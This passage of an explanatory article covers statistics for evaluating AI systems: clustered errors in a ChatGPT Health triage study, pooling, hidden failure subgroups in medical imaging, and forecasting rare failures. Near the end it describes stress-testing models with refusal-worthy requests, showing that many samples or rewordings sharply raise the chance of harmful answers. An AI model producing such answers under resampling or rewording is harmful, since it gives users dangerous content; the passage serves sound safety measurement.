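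The correlation depends on how similar the related cases are. It was 0.74 for versions of the same mathematics template but about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. Sixteen answers about one patient are much more like versions of the same template than like tasks from the same project.

A test with very few clusters contains little information about how much clusters differ. When Qiu estimated uncertainty by resampling whole clusters from the test itself, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and never when all the programming tasks came from a single project. Widening the ordinary intervals with a value of ρ from other data raised that rate to 93–98% on the tests with few clusters. An evaluator with only a few emergencies could likewise take ρ from an earlier, larger triage test, although Qiu cautions that ρ varies by model as well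 as by benchmark.

Ignoring clusters can also produce spurious relationships. For example, the link between ChatGPT Health's stated confidence and its accuracy was statistically significant (p < 0.001) until Ramaswamy and colleagues accounted for clustering by vignette (p = 0.47).

### What the wide interval undermines

How precise the 52% is depends on what it is meant to describe. NIST's February 2026 guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, separates two meanings of a benchmark score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

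For these four emergency vignettes alone, the only uncertainty comes from variation in the answers between conditions and attempts. The standard error is then about 4 points, and the interval for the miss rate is roughly 43% to 60%. The wider interval doesn't cast doubt on the finding that ChatGPT Health repeatedly gave these patients less urgent advice than the reference answer. It also doesn't weaken comparisons within a vignette, such as whether a relative's remark changes the advice, because the patient stays the same.

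We can infer very little about emergencies in general from the 52% miss rate. The system handled all four textbook emergencies correctly, and including them lowers the miss rate to 17% across six patients, with a rough interval from 0% to 54%. Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because they assume that the team picked its patients at random from all emergencies. The team wrote the scenarios itself and chose the textbook cases to see where the failures stopped.

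The evidence for the inverted U is stronger at its lower end than at its upper end. The supplementary tables of Ramaswamy and colleagues let readers calculate error rates for individual mild and moderate scenarios. The four scenarios at level A, where patients could safely stay at home, had error rates of 41%, 59%, 63% and 97%. At level B, where patients should have seen a doctor within weeks, the rates ranged from 0% to 22%. If each scenario counts as one case, the average error rate was 58 percentage points higher at level A than at level B, with a 95% interval from about 22 to 93. The drop in accuracy at the lower end is therefore unlikely to be due to which scenarios the team happened to write, provided the reference answers are right.

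ChatGPT Health's error rate was 28 points higher on emergencies than on level C cases, in which patients should have seen a doctor within 24–48 hours. But the emergency rate is based on two patients, so its standard error alone is 36 points. The study therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT Health does worse on emergencies in general than on level C cases.

NIST recommends that evaluators state whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, because the same error bar rarely suits both. In the triage data, the interval that treats all 64 answers as independent is too wide for benchmark accuracy and much too narrow for generalized accuracy.

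To estimate generalized accuracy, NIST suggests a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty along with the system's overall ability. In an evaluation of 22 language models on three benchmarks, mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages but with narrower intervals. Mixed models rely on more assumptions, such as how difficulty varies across questions, but evaluators can check some of these against the data.

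A mixed model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, a set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks. On questions about a table of penguins, the models were more consistent on each question, but their accuracy varied more between questions. The reverse was true on questions about logical fallacies. An evaluator who wanted a more precise score would gain relatively more from adding questions to the penguin task and from collecting repeated answers on the fallacy task.

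### The lowest of many estimates

Suppose a system is exactly 90% accurate in each of 20 strata, and an evaluator tests 50 independent cases from each. The standard error in each stratum is about 4 points. By chance alone, the lowest of the 20 scores will average about 82%, and there is a 39% chance that at least one stratum will score 80% or less. An evaluator who reports the worst stratum might therefore report a weakness that doesn't exist. With 200 cases in each stratum, the lowest score would average about 86%.

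The gap between the best and worst strata exaggerates differences even more, because it combines a lucky score with an unlucky one. In this example it would average about 15 points, although the true gap is zero. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common measures of the differences between groups have this upward bias, and that it is greatest when some groups are small. They recommend using the variance of the groups' accuracies instead, because its bias has a simple formula:

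expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error

If the observed variance between strata is 34 squared points and the average squared standard error is 18, subtracting the second from the first gives an estimated true variance of 16. The standard deviation between strata would then be about 4 points, compared with 5.8 before the correction.

The bootstrap, a standard way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, doesn't remove the bias. Resampling adds more random variation, so Lum and colleagues correct for that too. In a public income dataset where some combinations of race and gender had fewer than 50 people, the ordinary measures showed statistically significant differences in a model's performance. After the correction, the differences were no longer significant.

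The same problem occurs when a company tests several versions of a product and reports the result of the best one, which was probably helped by luck. Economists call this the winner's curse. In the simulations in *Valuing Winners* (2026), the bias was largest with small samples, noisy results and options of nearly equal quality. Some corrections went too far in these conditions. When one option was clearly ahead, there was little bias, and the uncorrected estimate was often the most accurate.

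*Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) studied clinical trials in which researchers use the data to choose a subgroup of patients. Its correction removed most, but not all, of the winner's curse.

If more cases are available, the simplest remedy is to test the worst stratum again on new ones. In the example with 20 equal strata, the stratum that scored 82% would score 90% on average in the second test, whereas a real weakness would persist. The evaluator should report the second result on its own, because combining it with the first would bring back part of the bias.

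### Many comparisons and strata chosen in advance

Significance tests have the same problem. If an evaluator tests each of 20 strata against a fixed standard at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false finding is 64% even if every stratum meets the standard. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here.

Holm's version is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. An evaluator can instead multiply the p-values by 20, 19 and so on, and keep the 5% threshold. Ramaswamy and colleagues used this method for their eight tests of race, gender, obstacles to care and misleading remarks. The smallest p-value, for the effect of remarks in two-answer cases, stayed below 0.001. The next smallest was 0.109, or 0.76 when multiplied by seven.

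These corrections also make real failures harder to detect. Suppose the true accuracy on one stratum of 50 cases is 75%, and the evaluator tests whether that accuracy differs from 90%. The chance of detecting the difference is about 84% without a correction and 49% with Bonferroni's. If the stratum consists of emergencies, missing a real weakness may do more harm than investigating a false one. An evaluator can use uncorrected results to decide which strata need more testing, and corrected results or new data to support public claims.

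Reducing the number of comparisons loses less statistical power than correcting for them. With 20 groups, comparing every pair takes 190 tests. Sutariya and Petersen's software takes only 20, because it compares each group with a single complementary group. For women under 25, for example, the complementary group is men aged 25 or over. Users can also set a minimum group size and limit how many characteristics the software combines.

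Sutariya and Petersen warn against picking subgroups to test after looking at the results. Someone who looks through hundreds of combinations of age, sex and symptoms will find one where the system did badly by chance, and an ordinary test of that combination doesn't account for the search. Writing down the strata beforehand avoids this, particularly if the evaluator chooses them because errors there would be serious. In the triage study, the accuracy curve wasn't one of the eight planned tests, but the four levels of urgency were part of the study's design, so the team didn't search for the strata that made the system look worst.

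Standard software can handle much of this work. For example, *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors and compares models question by question. Its methods are decades old, but its developers argue that evaluators lacked a convenient tool for applying them to language models. Evaluators still need to record which patient, passage or template each case came from, because software cannot group related cases without that information.

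### Borrowing information from other strata

When a stratum is too small to give a useful estimate, evaluators often drop it or merge it with others under a label such as "other". Either choice can hide a weakness. Partial pooling keeps the stratum but combines its result with information from the rest. A hierarchical model assumes that the strata's true accuracies vary around a common mean, estimates how much they vary, and moves each observed accuracy towards the mean:

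pooled estimate = mean + B × (observed − mean), where B = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies across strata, and σ is the standard error of a stratum's observed accuracy. A large stratum has a small σ, so its estimate barely moves. If the strata all have the same true accuracy, τ is zero and every estimate moves to the mean. Moving the estimates toward the mean also counteracts the bias of the minimum, because the most extreme scores move furthest unless they come from large strata.

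In the table below, the mean is 90% and τ is 4 points. For simplicity, σ is the standard error a stratum of that size would have at 90% accuracy.

| Cases in the stratum | Observed accuracy | B | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76% | 0.90 | 77% |
| 50 | 76% | 0.47 | 83% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.15 | 84% |

In the last row, the system got five of ten cases wrong. If its true accuracy were 90%, it would make at least that many errors in only about one in 600 such strata. The pooled estimate is still 84%, slightly higher than the estimate for the stratum where the system got 76% right. The model assumes that strata rarely differ from the mean by more than about 8 points, so most of the errors count as bad luck. If these ten cases were a rare kind of emergency, pooling would have hidden the failure that the evaluator most needed to find.

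An evaluator can reduce this risk by pooling only strata likely to be similar, such as different kinds of emergency, but not emergencies and sore throats. The model can also allow for occasional large outliers, so that it pulls extreme results less strongly toward the average. Whichever model the evaluator uses, they should report the raw counts next to the pooled estimates. Five errors in ten cases are a reason to test more cases of that kind, even if the pooled estimate looks acceptable.

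*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) pools data by modeling each group's performance from the characteristics that define it, so the estimate for a small group also uses data from groups that share some of those characteristics. On average, these estimates were considerably more accurate than estimates made separately for each group, especially for small groups, and they remained reliable for some groups with fewer than 25 cases. Pooling works less well if a system fails only on one particular combination of characteristics, because the failure doesn't appear in the data from related groups.

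Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that, of the methods they tried, only a hierarchical Bayesian model gave correct intervals for clustered questions at every sample size. That comparison favoured the model because they simulated the data under the same assumptions. When they tested it on data that didn't match its starting assumptions, it still generally did at least as well as the standard formula.

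## How are weak spots found when nobody has named them?

Error bars and pooling help only with strata that someone has already defined. But a category such as "collapsed lung" can contain distinct subsets that nobody has labelled, and a model can do much worse on some of them. Medical researchers call this hidden stratification. Evaluators can look for such subsets by reading the model's errors or by using an algorithm to group similar cases. They can also change one feature of a case and check whether the model's answer changes.

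### The missing chest drain

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that looked for 14 conditions, including collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. A radiologist who read through the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain.

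The collection didn't record drains, so the radiologist labelled them in the test images. The model's AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. Its alarms were correct 90% of the time when there was a drain and 60% when there wasn't. The model had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of the disease. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients doctors had already treated. A detector is supposed to find untreated patients, who are in far more danger.

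The researchers found gaps on other kinds of X-ray too. A model for hip fractures had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 that the radiologist classed as subtle. Another model, which sorted X-rays of limbs into normal and abnormal, did worst on degenerative joint disease, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.98 for images showing metal hardware. Poor labels may explain part of that gap, because the original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal.

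A radiologist has to notice a pattern before anyone can measure it, so the researchers also tried a simple clustering algorithm on the model's internal representation of each image. It worked well for collapsed lungs. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error cluster. The algorithm failed on the limb X-rays, where the high-error and low-error clusters contained almost the same share of images with hardware (29% and 26%).

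### Slice discovery, step by step

A slice is a group of cases on which a model does unusually badly, and slice discovery is the automated search for such groups. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early methods searched through recorded attributes, which works only if someone recorded the right ones. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that in medical imaging the important failures often don't line up with the data that developers have. Newer methods therefore usually work from the cases themselves:

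1. A neural network turns each image or text into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cases.
2. An algorithm clusters the cases, often using both the vectors and the behaviour of the model under test.
3. A person or a language model describes what the cases in each group have in common.
4. The evaluator measures the model's accuracy in each group on cases that played no part in forming the groups.

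In one widely used method, Domino, the second step fits a statistical model in which each group has its own typical content and its own typical predictions. In a version that leaves out the correct answers, the probability that a case belongs to group j is proportional to

P(j) × P(z | j) × P(ŷ | j)^γ

Here z is the case's vector, ŷ is the tested model's prediction, and γ sets how much the predictions affect the grouping. If γ is 0, the groups depend only on content. A large γ groups cases mainly by whether the model gave them the same prediction.

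Each step can hide a weakness. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches a network to ignore variation irrelevant to its task. If the errors come from a subtle difference in how a machine took the image, the vectors may no longer contain that difference. The descriptions can also mislead. *CB-SLICE* (2026) notes that a separate model that writes them has no access to the tested model's internal logic. The separate model might describe a group as "elderly patients" when the real cause is the portable scanner that hospitals use for people who can't stand.

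Some methods involve people in the search. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of asking GPT-5 whether to go north or south from Ulaanbaatar to Paris. GPT-5 had to answer in one word and wrongly answered "south". An algorithm could propose similar questions to find out whether the mistake is part of a wider pattern.

### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applied a simplified version of Domino to a model that detects enlarged hearts. The researchers used 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. They formed 15 groups using one tenth of the images and measured the model's performance on another tenth, 22,281 images. They compared these groups with 17 they had defined from the records, such as women, patients over 60 and images taken from the side.

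| | Groups from recorded data | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80–94% | 61–92% |
| Sensitivity | 39–60% | 10–98% |
| Share of patients with an enlarged heart | 10–24% | 8–61% |

The discovered groups differed more, even on sensitivity, which doesn't depend on how common the disease is. But the lowest group accuracy, 61%, is less informative than it looks, because the model labelled almost every image in that group positive. It caught 98% of the enlarged hearts and correctly cleared only 2% of the other patients, so its accuracy was nearly the same as the share of patients in the group who had an enlarged heart.

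The study's overall figures imply that roughly 58% of the model's positive predictions were correct across the whole test set, so positive predictions in the worst group were about as reliable as those overall. The algorithm had used the predictions to form the groups, and this group contained mostly positive ones. The model also ranked images within the group poorly, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.86 overall, but some drop is expected in any group of images with similar scores.

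Low sensitivity can arise in the same way, because a group made up mostly of negative predictions will contain many of the model's misses. When the researchers repeated the search with vectors from a different network, negative predictions were a defining feature of five groups, whose sensitivity ranged from 9% to 26%, compared with 47% for the model overall. An evaluator can check for this by setting γ to 0, or by testing whether the disease is as common in each group as the model's probabilities imply.

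Other groups shared a feature visible in the images. One group, on which the model was 76% accurate, contained many patients with pacemakers, which the original records didn't list. The researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, using the worst-group method of Sagawa and colleagues. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases rose modestly, from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had pacemaker labels.

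Tubes and other support devices were common in two of the groups, but the model caught 39% of enlarged hearts in one (with a margin of 18 points) and 15% in the other, and nothing in the records explained the gap. A third group had no strong link to any recorded attribute. The researchers argue that a hospital can still act on such a group by sending its patients to a specialist. Their version of the method doesn't use the correct diagnoses, so it can place a new patient in a group before anyone knows the diagnosis.

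The groups also depend on the network that produces the vectors. With a general-purpose network, no group was linked to lung disease, whereas a network trained on biomedical images and text produced four groups that were. Neither set is the correct one, so an evaluator who runs only one search will probably overlook some weak spots. In a test with known answers, the researchers added two artificial marks to the images, and the method separated all four combinations. That test was fairly easy because they had made the marks strong clues to the diagnosis.

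### Capability trees for language models

Benchmarks for language models often combine many skills into one score. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts a benchmark's questions into a tree. A language model first describes the skill each question requires, and another model turns the descriptions into vectors. An algorithm then splits the questions into clusters and keeps splitting each cluster until only single questions remain. A language model then names the skill at each branching point. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry that requires trigonometry.

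The method lists a node as a weakness if the model's accuracy there is significantly below a chosen threshold and all the node's sufficiently large branches are also weak. Without the second condition, it might report "algebra" when the model has trouble only with abstract algebra. The method doesn't correct for the number of nodes it tests, so some could qualify by luck. Zeng and colleagues therefore checked the listed weaknesses on held-out questions, and the models generally scored below the threshold on those too.

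A search for weak spots can also turn up flaws in the scoring rather than in the model. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of requests about communicating ethically on sensitive subjects. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused.

In *CRAFT*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tree by clustering 20,443 pairs, each combining a question about finance or law with one criterion for a good answer, such as citing the right statute. This can show which part of a long answer went wrong, which a tree of whole questions can't do. Weaknesses appeared at different depths of the tree, with stronger models sometimes failing only on narrow skills and weaker ones having trouble with broad areas.

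The researchers tested these diagnoses by generating training examples for each model's weak skills and retraining four small open models on them. In seven of eight comparisons, the retrained models scored higher on average on new benchmarks than models trained on examples chosen by EvalTree or at random, by 0.3 to 5.9 points. This is indirect evidence that the method had found real weaknesses. The individual pass rates are less certain, because they depend on an AI judge and a node needed only slightly more than 30 criteria to count. Each question had about 18 criteria on average, so a node's pass rate might come from very few independent questions.

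Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, group questions by what happens inside the model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. The model's score on concept c is an average over all questions, weighted by how strongly each one activates the concept:

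score(c) = (m₁s₁ + m₂s₂ + … + mₙsₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Here mᵢ is the model's result on question i and sᵢ is the strength of the concept in that question. Across ten benchmarks, the weakest concepts for Llama 3.1 8B included politely rejecting inappropriate requests and keeping professional boundaries. A concept may score low because it occurs in the hardest questions, not because the model handles it badly. The method also can't find a weakness involving a concept that the model doesn't represent.

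The same analysis can show what a set of benchmarks leaves out. Bohacek and colleagues found 314 concepts that were practically absent from all ten benchmarks, including one for an assistant explaining why it needs more information, which is an important skill for a health chatbot.

### Confirming a pattern on fresh cases

A search through many possible groups will turn up some that look bad by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested a procedure for weeding these out. The evaluator lists yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether a question is long, and splits the questions into two sets. On the first set, the evaluator compares error rates with and without each property, then shuffles the yes and no labels many times to see how large a difference chance produces. If a property's difference stands out from the shuffled results, the evaluator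 checks it on the second set, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least ten points.

They applied the procedure to answers from Claude Haiku 4.5. In documents they had designed themselves, the model got 65% of questions wrong when finding a code required three lookups and 7.5% when it required one. The procedure confirmed this pattern. On samples from two public benchmarks, it confirmed none of the 48 properties they proposed. In a separate analysis of one of the benchmarks, a 36-point difference in the first set shrank to 5 points in the second.

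Finding no confirmed patterns is weak evidence that the errors were spread evenly. The three samples contained only 115 to 160 questions each, and splitting them left even fewer for each stage. In simulations with samples of this size, the procedure confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for the procedure to confirm it about 80% of the time. A standard significance test with the same second stage confirmed the same patterns and would have raised fewer false alarms, so checking patterns on fresh data matters more than the shuffling.

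### Changing one feature of the same case

Confirming that a model does worse on a group doesn't show why. For example, collapsed lungs without a drain may also be smaller and harder to see. To find out whether a feature causes the errors, an evaluator can change only that feature of a case and compare the two answers. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this by adding a relative's remark to some triage messages. They told the journal's reviewers that they had standardised the clinical content so that differences in writing style or health literacy wouldn't obscure the effect of the context.

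Matched pairs also need fewer cases. Suppose a chatbot answers 200 cases with and without a reassuring remark, getting 140 right without the remark and 125 right with it. If these were two unrelated sets of 200 cases, the difference of 7.5 points would have a margin of error of about 9 points and could easily be due to chance. But if the pairs show that the remark turned 20 right answers into wrong ones and 5 wrong answers into right ones, the margin is about 5 points, because the difficulty of each case affects both of its answers. If the remark had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur only about 0.4% of the time.

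A language model may also give different answers to the same message. Evaluators can measure this by sending the original message several times. Without that check, they can't tell how many of the 25 changes the remark caused, although random changes should split about equally between the two directions.

Changing only one feature is harder than it seems. In the triage test, the messages stated the patient's race only when the patient was Black, so any effect could have come partly from mentioning race at all. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) raised a similar issue about the prompt, which required a letter, limited the model to the information in the message and discouraged clarifying questions. Comparing that prompt with a natural message changes all these features at once, so they also ran tests that isolated particular parts.

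### Several features at once

A factorial design tests every combination of the features. The triage test had four features with two settings each, so it had 16 conditions. Of the 480 answers to two-answer cases, half came from messages with a relative's remark and half from messages without one. Each half contained the same vignettes and equal numbers of men and women, of Black and white patients, and of patients with and without an obstacle to care, so none of these differences could distort the comparison.

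The same 480 answers can also be split 240 against 240 to compare each of the other three features. Four separate experiments of that size would have taken 1,920 answers. A factorial design can also show whether one feature changes the effect of another, for example whether a remark has more influence when the patient is a woman. Estimating such a combined effect as precisely as the effect of a single feature takes about four times as many answers.

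This design is less useful when most conditions change nothing, because extra versions of the same patient then add little information about other patients, as the previous section showed. Even the comparisons between conditions can then depend on a few cases. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether context affected under-triage using 224 answers to 14 clear vignettes at levels C and D. Their supplementary tables show that 33 of the 35 under-triages came from three vignettes about the asthma and ketoacidosis patients, and that nine of the 14 vignettes never produced one. They found no significant effect of race or gender in these cases, but this is weak evidence that there is none.

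An evaluator with a fixed number of messages can test more cases by using fewer conditions. Eight of the 16 conditions are enough to estimate the separate effect of each feature, as long as they are chosen to keep every feature balanced. The 960 messages could then have covered 120 vignettes instead of 60, although the evaluator could no longer tell some of the combined effects apart. Cases close to the boundary between two levels are especially useful, because even a small effect can change the answer.

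### What each approach misses

| Approach | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Strata chosen by experts | Accuracy on kinds of case known to be dangerous | Kinds that the experts didn't think of or that the data don't record |
| Groups found by an algorithm | Where errors gather, even without labels | Differences absent from the vectors, very small groups and causes |
| Tests by condition | Whether a feature changes the answer | Features nobody varied, and how common the feature is in real use |

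Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that even a careful list of subgroups can go out of date, for instance when a new treatment changes what X-rays look like. Reading through errors avoids that problem but depends on a person recognising the pattern, which is least likely when the dangerous cases are rare. All these approaches are limited to the cases the evaluator has, so an algorithm can't find a group of missed strokes if the test set contains no strokes.

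The approaches work best in combination, and evaluators could start with the emergencies missed in the triage test. ChatGPT Health often cited a reassuring detail to explain its milder advice: the asthma patient could speak in full sentences, and the ketoacidosis patient was alert and could keep down sips of water. Emergencies with such a detail may be a hidden stratum, but two patients are too few to tell. An evaluator could write several dozen new emergencies, each with and without a reassuring detail, have physicians confirm that both versions need the emergency department, and then test the system on them. If the system missed more of the versions with the detail, the detail would be a cause of the errors, and evaluators could report such emergencies as a separate stratum.

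## How can failures too rare for the test set be estimated?

A test can cover the right kinds of case and still show no failures if the failures are rare enough. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of passing a 1,000-case test without a mistake. If it then answers a million messages a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Running more cases is the simplest way to learn about such failures, but statisticians also have methods that need far fewer.

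### No failures in n cases

Suppose a system gets all n independent cases right. The highest failure rate p that remains plausible is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a large test of n cases produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits an earlier discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero.

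If a model passes all n test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 128 cases without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 2.3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so the evaluator needs about 47,000 cases with no second failure.

ChatGPT Health's 128 correct answers to textbook emergencies came from eight vignettes about only four patients, so they don't support that 2.3% bound for emergencies in general. The bound rises to 31% if each vignette counts as one case, and to 53% if each patient does. The effective sample size is between 4 and 128, and results with no failures can't narrow that range because they contain no information about how strongly failures cluster.

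Repeats do count in full towards the narrower question of how often the system fails on one particular message. Even then, a system that gives 16 correct answers in a row could still have a failure rate of 17% on that message.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Suppose one system always fails on 1 input in 10,000 and never on the rest. A second system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each time it answers, whatever the input. Both fail on average once in 10,000 answers, so an evaluator who runs 1,000 inputs once each has about a 10% chance of seeing a failure, whichever system they test.

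Running each of those inputs 100 times makes a failure of the second system almost certain to appear. The chance of seeing the first system fail stays at 10%, because repeating the same inputs doesn't test any new ones. Running 100,000 different inputs once each would probably reveal failures in both systems, but few evaluators have that many inputs.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five open models 313 requests that a model should refuse. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

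| Model | One answer per request | 10,000 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single answer came from always picking the model's most likely next word, so it never included the model's unusual choices. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B tied on that test but were ten points apart after 10,000 answers.

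The right-hand column is the opposite of all-k success, since it counts a request against the model if even one of 10,000 answers is bad. That makes it sensitive to mistakes by the AI judge that scored the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers, about 63% of requests with only safe answers would get at least one false alarm. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that false alarms were much rarer than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but a few requests may still be in this column by mistake.

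A failure rate estimated by repeating one wording of a request is also a poor guide to the rate for other wordings. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more likely to get a harmful answer. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the riskiest rewording.

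### Extrapolating from the largest risks

A clean test can still contain near misses. If one input has a 2% chance of drawing a bad answer and the others have almost none, that input shows how close the system comes to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest inputs in a small test to forecast the riskiest input in a much larger deployment. The tail here means the inputs with the highest failure probabilities. The method works as follows:

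1. For each of m test inputs, the evaluator estimates the probability p that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. The evaluator converts each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. The ten highest scores go on a graph against the share of inputs that score at least as high. For the highest score, the share is about 1/m.
4. The evaluator fits a straight line to those ten points, ln(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
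5. In a deployment of n inputs, the riskiest one should sit roughly where the share is 1/n. Solving the line for that share gives ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. The evaluator turns the score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, 1 in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line on this graph means the exponent shrinks by another third each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 inputs should therefore have a failure probability of about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%. The forecast rises to 1.7% for 100,000 inputs and 6.5% for a million.

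Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a straight line. The maximum of many random values tends towards one of three families of distribution, and one of them, the Gumbel, produces this pattern. But a given model isn't guaranteed to belong to that family.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models from 2024, using 100,000 machine-written requests for each of 19 pieces of dangerous information. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, or a key word in it. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can compute this without generating any answers. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast results for as many as 500,000. The table compares the method's average error, in orders of magnitude, with that of a simpler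 method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

| What they forecast | Tail method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| The highest probability for any request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| The share of requests above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| The chance of at least one harmful answer overall | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Since 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, the others must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests helped, and forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. A forecast that is too low gives a developer false reassurance. The tail method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

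The third row of the table covers the risk that at least one of many requests gets a harmful answer. For a million requests, each with a one-in-a-million chance of getting one, that risk is 63%. In the experiments, the overall risk could be high even when no individual request was likely to get a harmful answer.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of computing the probability of a fixed sentence. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude. But so few answers can't measure probabilities far below 0.2%, so this experiment covered much higher risks, which leave less room for large errors when measured in orders of magnitude.

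None of these experiments came near the scale of a popular chatbot. Forecasting from 1,000 test inputs to a billion extends the line across six orders of magnitude, twice as far as the longest forecast Jones and colleagues checked. They also drew the test and deployment requests from the same source, so only the number of requests changed.

Later work found the forecasts more prone to underestimate risk on real users' messages. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

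Their analysis separates three sources of error. Random variation in the ten highest scores usually raises the forecast, which may explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. Curvature in the tail can raise or lower it. If the test happens to lack a rare, risky kind of input, that lowers the forecast, possibly by a lot, and no method that uses only the common inputs can correct for it.

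### Sampling where failures are common

Importance sampling estimates a rare probability without waiting for the rare event. The evaluator draws answers from a substitute system that fails often, then weights each failure by how likely the real system was to produce that same answer. For k answers x₁ to xₖ, the estimate is

estimate = (1/k) × sum of h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here p(x) is the probability of answer x under the real system, q(x) is its probability under the substitute, and h(x) is 1 if the answer is bad and 0 otherwise.

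Suppose the real system can give two bad answers to a question. The evaluator can compute the probability of any answer once it appears, but doesn't know in advance which bad answers exist.

| | Real system | Substitute | Weight | Times drawn in 500 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answer 1 | 0.00008 | 0.10 | 0.0008 | 52 | 0.0416 |
| Bad answer 2 | 0.00002 | 0.10 | 0.0002 | 47 | 0.0094 |

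The contributions add up to 0.051, and dividing by 500 gives 0.000102. The true probability is 0.0001. If the evaluator had drawn 500 answers from the real system instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no bad answers.

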